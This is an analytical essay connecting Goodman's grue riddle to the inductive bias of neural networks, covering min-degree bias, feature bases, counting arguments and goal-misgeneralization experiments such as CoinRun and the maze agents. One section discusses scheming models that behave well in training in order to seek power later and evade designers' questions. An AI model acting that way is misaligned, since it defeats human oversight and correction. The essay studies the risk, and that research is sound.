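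Parity, the product of all the inputs, is an extreme case. Suppose a network is trained on the parity of 15 inputs, using only examples in which at most six of the inputs are −1. By another theorem of Abbe and colleagues, the min-degree interpolator then has a mean squared error of more than nine million, although the right answer is always +1 or −1.

The preference was also weaker in an ordinary network with four hidden layers than in the Transformer, and very large training steps weakened it too. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards symmetry could counteract it, but a designer has to know beforehand that the wanted function is symmetric.

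### How the coding of numbers changes what networks learn

Network inputs often take more than two values, which gives designers more ways to code them. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, consider a network that has to multiply two numbers but is trained only on pairs in which at least one of them is 1. For those pairs, x₁x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has a lower degree, so the network may learn to add instead of multiply.

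The function a random features model learns depends partly on how the input values are coded. They can be coded as roots of unity, which are points spaced evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane. With two values, these points are +1 and −1. Pushkin and colleagues prove that with this coding, the model approaches an interpolator of the lowest possible degree, as it does when inputs take only two values.

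With ordinary numbers, it may not. Their counterexample is almost trivial. The wanted output is always 1, the first input is always 1 in training, and each of the other inputs takes at least three values. The min-degree interpolator is the constant 1. But if the hidden units apply the function (1 + x)², the network approaches

(2/5)x₁ + 3/5

So if x₁ is −1 in a later case, the output is 0.2, not 1. Small weights go together with low degree when all the inputs are +1 or −1, because the components of a random feature then do not overlap. This connection may not hold when the inputs take more values, since the components then overlap.

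The activation function also matters. On the same task with inputs drawn from a bell curve, the coefficient of x₁ was about 0.37 with the squared function, 0.43 with the ReLU and 0.007 with the S-shaped sigmoid. In another setting, with very small random weights, Pushkin and colleagues prove that networks with suitable polynomial activations approach the lowest possible degree, even with ordinary numbers.

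They also trained a Transformer on the multiplication task with the values −1, 0 and 1. Its function settled close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

which has degree 4. The formula looks complicated, but for these three values it is just the smaller of the two numbers. The table compares the possible answers for the pairs that never occurred in training.

| Unseen pair | Product | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Transformer's function |
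|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 and 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

"Take the smaller number" is at least as short in English as "add them and subtract one", but it is more complex when measured by degree. This suggests that degree may be a good measure of what is simple for a network only when the inputs are +1 and −1.

The Transformer experiment is weaker evidence about coding than the results for random features. Abbe and colleagues had found that a Transformer learned x₁ + x₂ − 1 when the values were only +1 and −1, but they stopped training once the loss was low. Pushkin and colleagues trained until the coefficients settled, and used a larger step size in the run that settled. With the smaller step size, the coefficients had still not settled after six million steps, though x₁x₂ seemed to have a substantial coefficient. On a different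 task, where the output was always 1, the Transformer did learn the constant, even with inputs from −2 to 2.

### Designs that make other features basic

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, study how a network trained on short problems handles longer ones. They treat the extra positions as inputs that never varied in training. As Mingard and colleagues noted when discussing simplicity, no learner does better than any other on average across all the functions that fit the training data. A learner can therefore succeed on longer problems only if its bias suits the task.

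Chen and colleagues prove that different designs lead to min-degree interpolators in different sets of basic functions. Their clearest example is a simplified Transformer in which one position's influence on another depends only on the two positions. Engineers can encode positions for the network in two ways.

- An *absolute* code gives each position its own description. Training leaves the weights for positions beyond the training length at zero (in the limit of very small starting weights), so the network ignores them.
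- A *relative* code describes only the distance between two positions. If the network has learned how neighbours affect each other at the start of a problem, it uses the same weight for neighbours further along.

The absolute code works like the separate feature for each kind of stone, which left the model with no prediction about late stones. With the relative code, the network can handle longer problems if the intended function depends only on distances that occurred in training.

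The researchers then built a relative code for addition problems in which the two numbers have different lengths, so digits that belong together aren't at a fixed distance from each other. The code compares each digit's distance from markers such as the plus sign. A Transformer with this code trained on four-digit addition and, after long training, solved five-digit problems with nearly perfect accuracy. A Transformer with the ordinary relative code failed on the longer problems. In a copying task with training lengths of one to five, only the new code worked for lengths of six to ten.

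The engineers succeeded because they knew how addition works. They already knew which continuation was correct and chose the network's features to produce it.

### Does a trained network have a definite feature basis?

The view requires a fact about which features a network has. But the activity of a hidden layer is a list of coordinates, and rotating the axes leaves the network computing exactly the same function if the next layer's weights undo the rotation. Colour might lie along one axis before the rotation and be spread over several afterwards. Scholz and Vosgerau raise a similar worry about conceptual spaces. If rotating the best division of a space gives another that is just as good, the choice between them looks arbitrary. They report Igor Douven's reply that the best divisions are still a very small fraction of the possible ones.

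Rotating the coordinates does not change the function that the linear model learns for the stones, because rotation preserves the similarity of any two stones and the sum of the squared weights. The similarities are facts about the model that do not depend on the axes chosen to describe the stones, which fits a remark by Quine that Hubálek (2025) quotes: "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds."

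Other training procedures do depend on the axes. Adam, a common one, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and Abbe and colleagues used it for their Transformers. In a simplified version, every weight takes steps of the same size and the data determine only the direction. With the features 2c and g, the two weights grow together until each is 1/3, and the output for a late green stone is 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the features to (2c + g)/√2 and (2c − g)/√2. The weights again grow together, but g cancels out and the model learns exactly c. The output for a late green stone is now 1, although the features carry the same information as before.

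A network's behaviour also doesn't reveal how strongly it represents a feature. If an engineer multiplies all the weights leading into a ReLU unit by four and divides the weights leading out of it by four, the network's output stays the same for every input. But if the engineer then replaces the last layer with a new one trained from zero, the new layer receives the unit's feature at four times its original strength. In the example with the stones, this could raise a from ½ to 2 and change the answer for a late green stone from −0.6 to 0.6. Two networks that behave identically could therefore project different predicates after the same further training.

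A trained network has a definite feature basis at each layer, but these bases depend on the weights and the training procedure as well as on the function the network computes. Each layer has its own similarities, which change during training. The random features model is easier to analyse because its hidden features stay fixed. In most networks, the features change during the same training that determines which interpolator the network learns, so a researcher who measures them at the start may wrongly predict which one it will be.

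### The case for trusting a learned basis

A grue speaker can match any argument about words by swapping the words, but she can't do this with an argument about features. If a network represents colour more strongly than grueness, that is a fact about its weights, and it stays true in her language. She would describe the feature differently but calculate the same output for a late green stone.

Features can also have a record of past usefulness that words in a made-up language lack. A network trained on many kinds of images has used the same features in many tasks. A feature for colour would have helped it recognize fruit, road signs and birds, while a feature that combines colour with the date of the photograph would seldom have helped. Quine makes the same argument about natural selection. In both cases, the features were useful before anyone posed the question about emeralds, so nobody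 chose them to favour one answer to it.

Researchers can also inspect a network's features. In the stones example, anyone who knew the value of a could predict the output of 0.6 without showing the model a late stone. Real networks are much harder to analyse, but in principle researchers could measure which inputs a network treats as similar and then estimate what it will do in an unseen region. If they wanted a different result, they could change the coding, as Chen and colleagues did, or the strength of a feature. The view that past use decides offers no comparable way to intervene, because nobody can change the history of the word "green".

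Of the four views so far, this one best accounts for which interpolator a network will learn. It explains why networks with the same data and training loss can give opposite answers, and it sometimes predicts the answer exactly. Simplicity is also a better predictor when we measure it in the network's own features.

### Where the features came from

This view faces a regress if it is meant to explain which generalization is warranted. The learner got its features from finite data too, and those data also fit incompatible generalizations. Everything that shaped human colour vision happened before t. If our ancestors had included people to whom blue things after t would look just like green things before t, those people would have picked the same berries as everyone else and left as many descendants, so natural selection could not have eliminated them. Similarly, a network feature that responds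 to green before t and to blue afterwards would have reduced the loss on earlier training data exactly as much as a feature for green.

One could appeal to simplicity and say that a feature that tracks grue would need a clock, and that selection and training tend to remove useless parts. But a grue speaker would say that our eyes are the ones that change at t. One could also say that the learner already preferred the colour feature, but then we can ask where that preference came from. In a network, it traces back to the architecture and the coding of the inputs, which engineers chose based on what they themselves find similar.

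The regress is less damaging when earlier training covered the region that the latest round leaves out. Nobody has examined an emerald from after t, but a network can learn about coins from ordinary photographs before it learns to play a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level. Its features would then reflect evidence that the game doesn't provide. Experiments are needed to find out whether earlier features guide later goals in this way. Earlier training doesn't weaken the regress for a region that none of the training data covers.

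Quine would accept that the explanation is circular. He saw philosophy as part of science, with no independent standpoint from which to justify science as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he denies that his approach rests on any foundation outside science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes his favourite image, taken from Otto Neurath, of science as a boat that its crew has to repair piece by piece while staying afloat. On this view, we may use biology to explain why our inductions tend to succeed, even though biology relies on induction.

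This is a reasonable reply to someone who demands a proof that emeralds will stay green, because nobody can provide one. But it doesn't remove Goodman's symmetry, because a community that saw grue things as similar could give the same reply in defense of its own inductions. Its members could not check their sense of similarity against the future any more than we can check ours.

Engineers may not have to settle that dispute. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a short computer file of comments on the essay, says that natural kinds are among the problems AI researchers must evade rather than solve. Designers can take human science for granted and ask only whether a network groups its inputs as they do. But Quine's reply assumes that someone will revise the standard of similarity when predictions fail. People do this throughout their lives, but a network can't revise its features once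 its weights stop changing. Its designers will know to retrain it only if they notice the failure.

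## The view that no choice is neutral and more evidence is needed

A network's feature basis can favour green over grue, but the data that shaped the basis fitted both. Some philosophers and computer scientists think every answer to the riddle will face the same problem, because nobody can extend a finite record to new cases without preferring some properties to others, and the record can't justify the preference. If they are right, no way of choosing between the rival hypotheses is neutral, and the useful response is to collect evidence from cases where the hypotheses make different predictions.

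### Why all learners are equal on average

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996, makes part of this view precise. As Neth (2026) puts it in *Gruesome predictions*, all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy if every possible state of the world is equally probable.

For example, the network that accepts or rejects stones was trained only on stones from before the date, so any of four rules could be the right one for late stones. The table shows how many of the two kinds of late stone each interpolator gets right.

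| Right answers for late green and late blue stones | "Accept green" | "Accept grue" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, no | 2 | 0 |
| yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 0 | 2 |

Both average one correct answer out of two, and so does a learner that tosses a coin. The same holds in general. For any input outside the training data, half of the yes-or-no functions that fit the data give yes and half give no, so any prediction is right for half of them.

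Few people believe that every function is equally likely to be the right one. But anyone who rejects that assumption has to treat some functions as more probable than others before seeing the data, and has to say which ones.

### Two emeralds

Neth works through the smallest case in which this choice matters. Someone will observe two emeralds, each green or blue, so there are four possible sequences: GG, GB, BG and BB. The probability that the second is green, given that the first is, equals the probability of GG divided by the combined probability of GG and GB, so the prior determines it before anyone looks at an emerald.

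The obvious prior gives each of the four possible color sequences for two emeralds a probability of 1/4. If the first emerald is green, the probability that the second is green is still 1/2. Even after ninety-nine green emeralds, the hundredth is as likely to be blue as green, because under this prior the colors are independent, like tosses of a fair coin. The mathematician George Boole noticed the problem in 1854.

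Someone who wants to learn from experience could instead treat the possible *numbers* of green emeralds as equally probable. "Both green", "both blue" and "one of each" then get 1/3 each, and GB and BG share the last third. A grue speaker can apply the same rule to the number of grue emeralds, where an emerald is grue if it is first and green or second and blue, and bleen otherwise. GB then means that both are grue, BG that both are bleen, and GG and BB that one is grue and the other bleen.

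| Equally probable at the start | GG | GB | BG | BB | Second green, given first green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Every number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Every number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A green first emerald makes a green second one more likely for the English speaker and less likely for the grue speaker, although both began by thinking the first emerald equally likely to be green or blue. More evidence from before t makes their predictions differ more. If t falls between the ninety-ninth emerald and the hundredth, and the first ninety-nine are green, the English speaker gives the hundredth a 100/101 probability of being green, and the grue speaker gives it 1/101.

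No prior can treat green and grue alike and still learn. Replacing "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" exchanges GG with GB, and BB with BG. A prior unchanged by this exchange must give GG and GB the same probability, so after a green first emerald, the probability that the second is green is exactly 1/2.

Another idea is to require that the order of the colours make no difference, a condition called *exchangeability*. This excludes the grue speaker's prior once there are three emeralds, the first of them from before t. Her prior gives GBB a probability of 1/4 and BBG only 1/12, although each sequence contains one green stone and two blue ones. But she can require exchangeability for "grue" and "bleen" instead, and the English speaker's prior then fails.

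### Titelbaum's theorem

Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proves a similar result that covers every account of evidence, including those that don't use probabilities. He considers a relation that holds when a body of evidence favours one hypothesis over another, whoever happens to be judging. Evidence can't favour each of two hypotheses over the other. Two further conditions look just as reasonable:

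- *Substantivity*: evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis over another without logically settling either. For example, if someone draws a number from 1 to 10 at random and it is at most 5, this favours "it is odd" over "it is between 4 and 7", since three of the five remaining numbers are odd and only two are in that range.
- *Identical treatment of predicate permutations*: suppose that exchanging some predicates turns each hypothesis into its rival and leaves the content of the evidence unchanged. Then the evidence favours neither.

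Titelbaum proves that no relation can meet both. Given any evidence and any two hypotheses without special logical connections to it or to each other, he constructs a language in which such an exchange exists. For emeralds, Goodman's words already provide the exchange. Suppose the evidence is that an emerald examined before t is green, and the two hypotheses are that the next one, examined after t, is green and that it is blue. If we exchange "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen", the evidence still describes the stone correctly, but each hypothesis becomes the other.

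Any relation that favours one prediction must therefore favour some properties before the evidence comes in. This also applies to a wise judge who follows no formal rules. The judge can't learn from the evidence which properties to prefer, because that would require already knowing which hypotheses about properties the evidence favours. Titelbaum raises the same difficulty for Lewis's natural properties.

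Titelbaum sees three ways out. People might know without any evidence which properties are special. Evidence might favour hypotheses although nobody can ever tell when it does. Or what evidence favours might depend partly on the person assessing it, which is the option he prefers.

The theorem leaves open whether some preferences are better than others. People may be right to prefer green to grue, but they didn't learn that preference from the emeralds alone. A network's preference is its inductive bias, and every network has one, so no network's choice of goal can serve as a neutral standard.

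### Counting the goals that fit training

Many predictions about future AI systems start from the argument that we should expect training to produce an unintended goal, because nearly all the goals that would produce good behaviour in training are unintended. In this form, the argument treats those goals as equally probable, like the prior under which we could learn nothing about emeralds.

The philosopher and AI researcher Joe Carlsmith gives a more careful version in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a *schemer* as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He puts the chance that a model will be a schemer at about 25% if it is goal-directed, understands its situation, is somewhat better than human-level, and is trained with today's basic methods on long, varied tasks.

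Carlsmith's *strict* counting argument is that a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. More schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a *hazy* argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so unless someone can explain why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is not especially principled.

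Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions do very badly on other problems. By the strict argument's logic, the trained network should do very badly too, but in practice such networks generalize.

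Training can also produce the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-back data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on the test set, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training from a nearby starting point produced a network that scored 98.5%.

They blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nobody has a reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. For a die, the rule works when applied to the six faces but not when applied to every angle at which the die could come to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a blog post from May 2026, uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand about a random chord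 of a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if "random" means choosing two endpoints, 1/2 if it means choosing a point along a radius, and 1/4 if it means choosing a midpoint anywhere in the disk.

The same thing happens with goals. If the candidates for the coin agent are "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level", the intended goal has a probability of 1/2. If we divide the second candidate into "keep moving right", "touch the last wall" and "stand where the coins used to be", the probability falls to 1/4, although nothing about the agent has changed.

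Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals can be counted. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since both aims produce the same snaps in its usual surroundings. Belrose and Pope think neither answer is uniquely correct, because a goal is only our way of summarizing behaviour, and evolution and training need only produce the right behaviour in situations likely to arise. They may be right about frogs, but a frog will still either snap at a black pellet or leave it alone. We can therefore ask how a system will behave in situations it has not encountered, even if we stop describing this as a question about its goals.

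### What is left of the count

Carlsmith has answered with a comparison. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to give "Chinese" a fairly high probability. If we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we learn little about where he ate, even though we learn something about his leisure. Carlsmith argues that, similarly, the discovery that networks don't overfit is not evidence that they avoid scheming until someone identifies a property that training favours and schemers lack.

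Belrose and Pope suggest that one tendency of networks counts against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. This is a serious point if we describe the schemer by its behaviour. If we describe it by its goal, nothing changes, since it seeks power both before and after the sign. Which description matters depends on the features the network computes with, as it did for green and grue.

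Another reply is to count the settings that produce each function, rather than the functions themselves. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. Suppose a machine has 100 bits of memory. A rule that takes 20 bits to state leaves 80 free, so 2^80 settings of the memory produce it, while a 30-bit rule has only 2^70. If every setting is equally probable, the shorter rule is about a thousand times more likely. The prediction that networks won't generalize therefore comes from counting functions, and it reverses if we count settings instead.

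Byrnes thinks the corrected count still supports the worry about goals. He argues that a specification that leaves the goal to whatever is in memory is shorter than one that must also spell out "helpfulness". For a model capable of scheming, almost any goal is also compatible with perfect training behaviour, because giving the right answers serves that goal. He concedes that agents like the one in the coin game can't scheme, and that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. His comparison of lengths also depends on the network's features, since a network that already represents helpfulness might need very few additional bits to specify it as the goal.

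The dispute flared up again after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a critique of the book, their central thesis is that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones. The critics complain that the arguments are not rooted in evidence. The book's website explains why a system might pursue something other than what it was trained for: ["Because there are many ways to perform well in training."]

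A critic commenting under Belrose and Pope's essay objected that this reason proves too much, because image classifiers and speech synthesizers also have many ways to perform well in training, and they work. A defender replied that the count should be weighted by how strongly networks favour each function, and that on any reasonable weighting the unwanted generalizations still far outnumber the wanted ones. Others defended the book by arguing that a bias toward simple functions gives no assurance that the simplest function fitting the data is safe. The critic's complaint was that the argument should be about inductive bias, which the book's metaphors leave out. He had not claimed that a bias toward simplicity assures safety.

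By this stage neither side defends a bare count, and both need to know which functions training favours, so they agree on more than they seem to. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes the point with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet natural selection has produced legs repeatedly. When a reader objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of measuring the space of goals, the author answered that this was itself a counting argument, applied to the ways of measuring.

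The failure of the strict argument removes a reason to be confident of disaster, but it doesn't justify confidence in safety. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. The faults of the principle of indifference leave that probability open, so the estimate has to rest on their claims about inductive bias, which they discuss only briefly.

### Grue as a fault in the sample

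Better evidence might settle the matter if preferences can't. Frank Jackson's test for hypotheses applies a general condition on when a sample is good evidence about things outside it. Suppose all the As we have observed are B and also have a further feature H. On Jackson's *counterfactual condition*, the sample doesn't support the claim that As without H are B if we know that the observed As would not have been B without H. For example, a diner who has seen only cooked lobsters has seen only red ones. She knows they would not have been red uncooked, so she shouldn't expect a live lobster to be red.

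For emeralds, H is "examined before t", so the sample in the gemologist's drawer supports "green" for later emeralds and not "grue".

Given Dorst's point about similarity, a grue speaker could insist that if her emeralds had stayed in the ground until after t, they would still have been grue, and therefore blue. Warren (2021) distinguishes two versions of this challenge and thinks they fail for different reasons. He also notes that, in one philosopher's terminology, people who disagree about what would have happened have different evidence. That description seems right, because they disagree about the stones already in the drawer. But our view of those stones rests on earlier inductions, which a determined grue speaker would also dispute.

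In 2003 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith connected Jackson's idea to the way scientists collect data. He treats grue as a sampling problem, in which observing things affects whether they have the property in question. A statistician has the same problem if people answer a survey differently because an interviewer is present. Even a large number of such answers is a poor guide to what others think in private.

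Random sampling is the standard remedy, and Neth considers whether it breaks the symmetry. A prior that is certain of GB (green, then blue) and rules out BG (blue, then green) is exchangeable in the grue speaker's sense. But it can't describe random picks from emeralds whose colours don't depend on when they are observed, because a green stone and a blue stone could then turn up in either order. This argument doesn't depend on which words are basic, but it assumes that colour is independent of when the emeralds are observed, and the grue speaker would assume the same about grueness.

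The proportion of emeralds that are green and the proportion that are grue can't both stay constant across t, unless exactly half of the stones are green. If three emeralds in four are green both before and after t, then three in four are grue before t and only one in four afterwards. Anyone with samples from both sides of t could see which proportion stays constant. The gemologist can't get such samples, because no sampling method reaches emeralds that nobody will examine until after t. The designers of a training environment often can, because they control what varies in it. When two goals always coincide, they can add situations in which the goals differ and observe what the network does.

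### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, of 10, for touching a coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In testing, the researchers put it anywhere the agent could reach, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

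The training levels differed a great deal in layout, but the coin's placement, the only feature that distinguished the two goals, never varied. The researchers then trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go after the coin, and higher proportions helped more.

This result supports the demand for more evidence, but a bias also contributed. The extra levels ruled out "always run to the end" as a perfect policy, but not "go after the coin, except in levels with some feature that none of these had" or the countless other policies that fit. The agents still learned something close to the intended goal. A little new evidence was enough because the network was already biased toward simple coin-seeking over its stranger alternatives.

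The same remedy was less effective in another game. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to go to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner and enlarged the region in stages. The new positions showed that the corner itself didn't matter, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The same thing happened with the agent that kept gathering shields.

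Further tests can also distinguish between versions of a mistaken goal. "Reach the end of the level" might mean "keep moving right" or "get to the wall", and the original test didn't separate the two. The researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept moving right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there. Yet the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the training of the agent's behaviour, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. One training run had thus produced two components that generalised differently from the same data.

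### Asking which hypothesis is intended

To think of moving the coin, someone must already suspect that the agent might be following the wall. A learner that noticed the ambiguity could instead ask which goal was intended. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this with an old fable about a network trained to recognize tanks in photographs. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognize sunshine. A person given the same photographs might have asked, "Do you mean tanks or sunny days?"

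Computer scientists have methods for choosing which examples to ask a person to label, but these usually search for the exact boundary of a concept the learner has already settled on. The tank network might show its user meaningless grids of pixels at medium brightness. The user would label them "not a tank", and the network would infer that tanks require very bright sunshine, which only makes the boundary of the wrong concept more precise. To do better, it has to detect that a second concept also fits the training examples. Arbital suggests blocking the concept already learned and training again to see whether the network finds another, or checking whether the positive examples share something that the learned concept leaves out.

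Stuart Armstrong's work on *concept extrapolation* starts from cases where features that used to occur together no longer do. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a collection of face images for testing this. In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". The learner then sees images where the word and the expression conflict, and it should produce several possible meanings for the labels instead of committing to one.

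It isn't obvious how many candidate rules there should be. In Armstrong's simplest case, each training image has two handwritten digits, one above the other, which are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could use the upper left curve of one zero, or any other part of either digit, so there are hundreds of possible rules. Further data, which need no labels, reduce these to a useful number. If the learner sees many images with a zero above a one, the relevant choice is between the top and bottom digits, but that changes if it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match.

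Armstrong hopes that the same approach will work for values, but he doesn't think any theory guarantees it. Suppose an AI learns about happiness from videos of happy people. The hypothesis that fits best is that the designers want such videos, so the AI might fill the universe with them. Armstrong says he strongly believes, but hasn't proved, that a learner that understands the world well would rank "they want people to be happy" among the next-best hypotheses, far ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

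In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn turned a similar idea into a general training method called DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". One network has several output layers, or *heads*, and each head must fit the labelled training data. The network also receives unlabelled inputs from the new setting, and training pushes the heads to answer these independently of one another. A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree, and the method keeps the head that does best on them. The researchers reported success on image and text tasks, including some in which a misleading feature had matched the right one perfectly in training.

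Whether this method would separate green from grue depends on the unlabelled stones. If they include equal numbers of all four kinds, "accept green" and "accept grue" agree on half of them, and the answer from one gives no information about the answer from the other. The rules are then independent, as the method requires, and one label for a late stone would decide between them. But if all the unlabelled stones are late, the rules always give opposite answers, so each answer determines the other. The method would then penalize this pair as heavily as two identical heads. It would have to settle on another pair, and might not offer the user the choice between green and grue.

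Asking the user also works only if there are few candidates. In the earlier example with 512 unseen inputs, each label from a user eliminates half of the remaining yes-or-no functions, so identifying the right one would take 512 labels. One question is enough to choose between two heads because the network's bias has already ruled out every other function, perhaps including the one the user wanted.

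### The region that remains

When t passes and the next emerald turns out to be green, Goodman's original grue hypothesis is false, but a new one with a later date fits everything seen so far. The same happens with any finite addition to the data, as long as some inputs are still missing. In the formula for the gap, let m(x) be 0 for every input in the enlarged data set and 1 for all others. Then f(x) + m(x)Δ(x) matches the new data exactly, whatever Δ is. In CoinRun, the levels with randomly placed coins all contained a single coin, so they left open what the agent would do with two.

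Designers can still choose which region to leave unseen. If they can draw test cases at random from the situations in which the system will operate, they don't need to know which variables matter. If a system passes all of 300 such tests, they can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 1% of those situations. This result doesn't show where the failures occur or how bad they are, and it holds only while the situations stay the same.

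Neither method works when the variable is whether training has ended. "Training has ended" is false in every training example, just as "examined after t" is false of every emerald in the drawer. Designers can move a coin or put false dates in the inputs, but they can't include a real case from after the end of training. This hardly matters for most systems, because nothing in the input reveals whether training has ended. It matters for a model that can tell the difference and has a reason to act on it. Carlsmith's schemer would give the intended answer to every question its designers asked, so keeping several hypotheses and asking which is meant would not expose it.

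## Do networks trained alike choose the same goal?

If the architecture and the input features determined which goal a network learns, runs that differ only in their random seed would agree on inputs not covered by the training data. Disagreement between such runs would show that the learned goal depends partly on chance.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in computer-generated mazes. The line appeared in a different place each time, so the agent couldn't rely on position, as the CoinRun agent had. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting occasions when it had to pass through the red line to get there. "Reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" had fitted every training maze equally well, and the agent had apparently learned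 the first. They reported consistent behaviour across several seeds in each of their experiments.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it. This erased the line in about half of the mazes and the gem in about a fifth, so the agent often couldn't see the object it appeared to reject. They built a smaller maze in which both objects stay visible. Training an agent there takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

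The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set both the starting weights and the particular mazes. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem, so agents that had behaved alike in the first test differed in the second.

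### What the agents could see

The explanation seems to lie in how computers code colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so a yellow object shows up in two grids, or channels. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line |
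| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

Suppose an agent has learned to find its goal through the green channel. It can't see a red line in that channel, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, it can see both objects and may choose the line because its shape is familiar. Someone watching would conclude that the agent cares about colour in the first test and shape in the second, although it relies on the same channel both times. An agent that uses the red channel would do the reverse.

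Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line. That is good evidence for the channel explanation, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had probably learned something about shape too. A pure red line is visible in only one channel, so the researchers expected agents trained on it to agree, but those agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which doesn't fit the channel explanation.

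The researchers call the choice of colour channel arbitrary because training doesn't determine it. Either channel is enough to find a yellow line, and a new random seed can change which one the agent uses. The agents don't behave erratically, since they reach an object in about four steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent that moves at random. An arbitrary choice can still favour one channel. With the original textured backgrounds, far more agents chose the gem over a red line than over a green one, and the researchers suspect this is because the textures contain more of some colours than others.

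Some outcomes are rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If that is the true rate, a researcher who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing such a case.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite of the original result in a different maze. They trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, and shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. Their red and blue each use a single colour channel, their objects are larger in the agent's view, and they used a different network, so it isn't clear which change mattered. The preferences were coherent, in that scores assigned to the objects for each agent correctly predicted which of two objects it would choose more often in about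 90% of the pairs held back for testing. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they can't say how many of these preferences would reappear if the agents were retrained with a different seed.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Researchers had already found the same pattern in language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) *fine-tuned* 100 copies of BERT, an early Transformer trained on general text. That is, they trained each copy further on a narrower task, deciding whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer.

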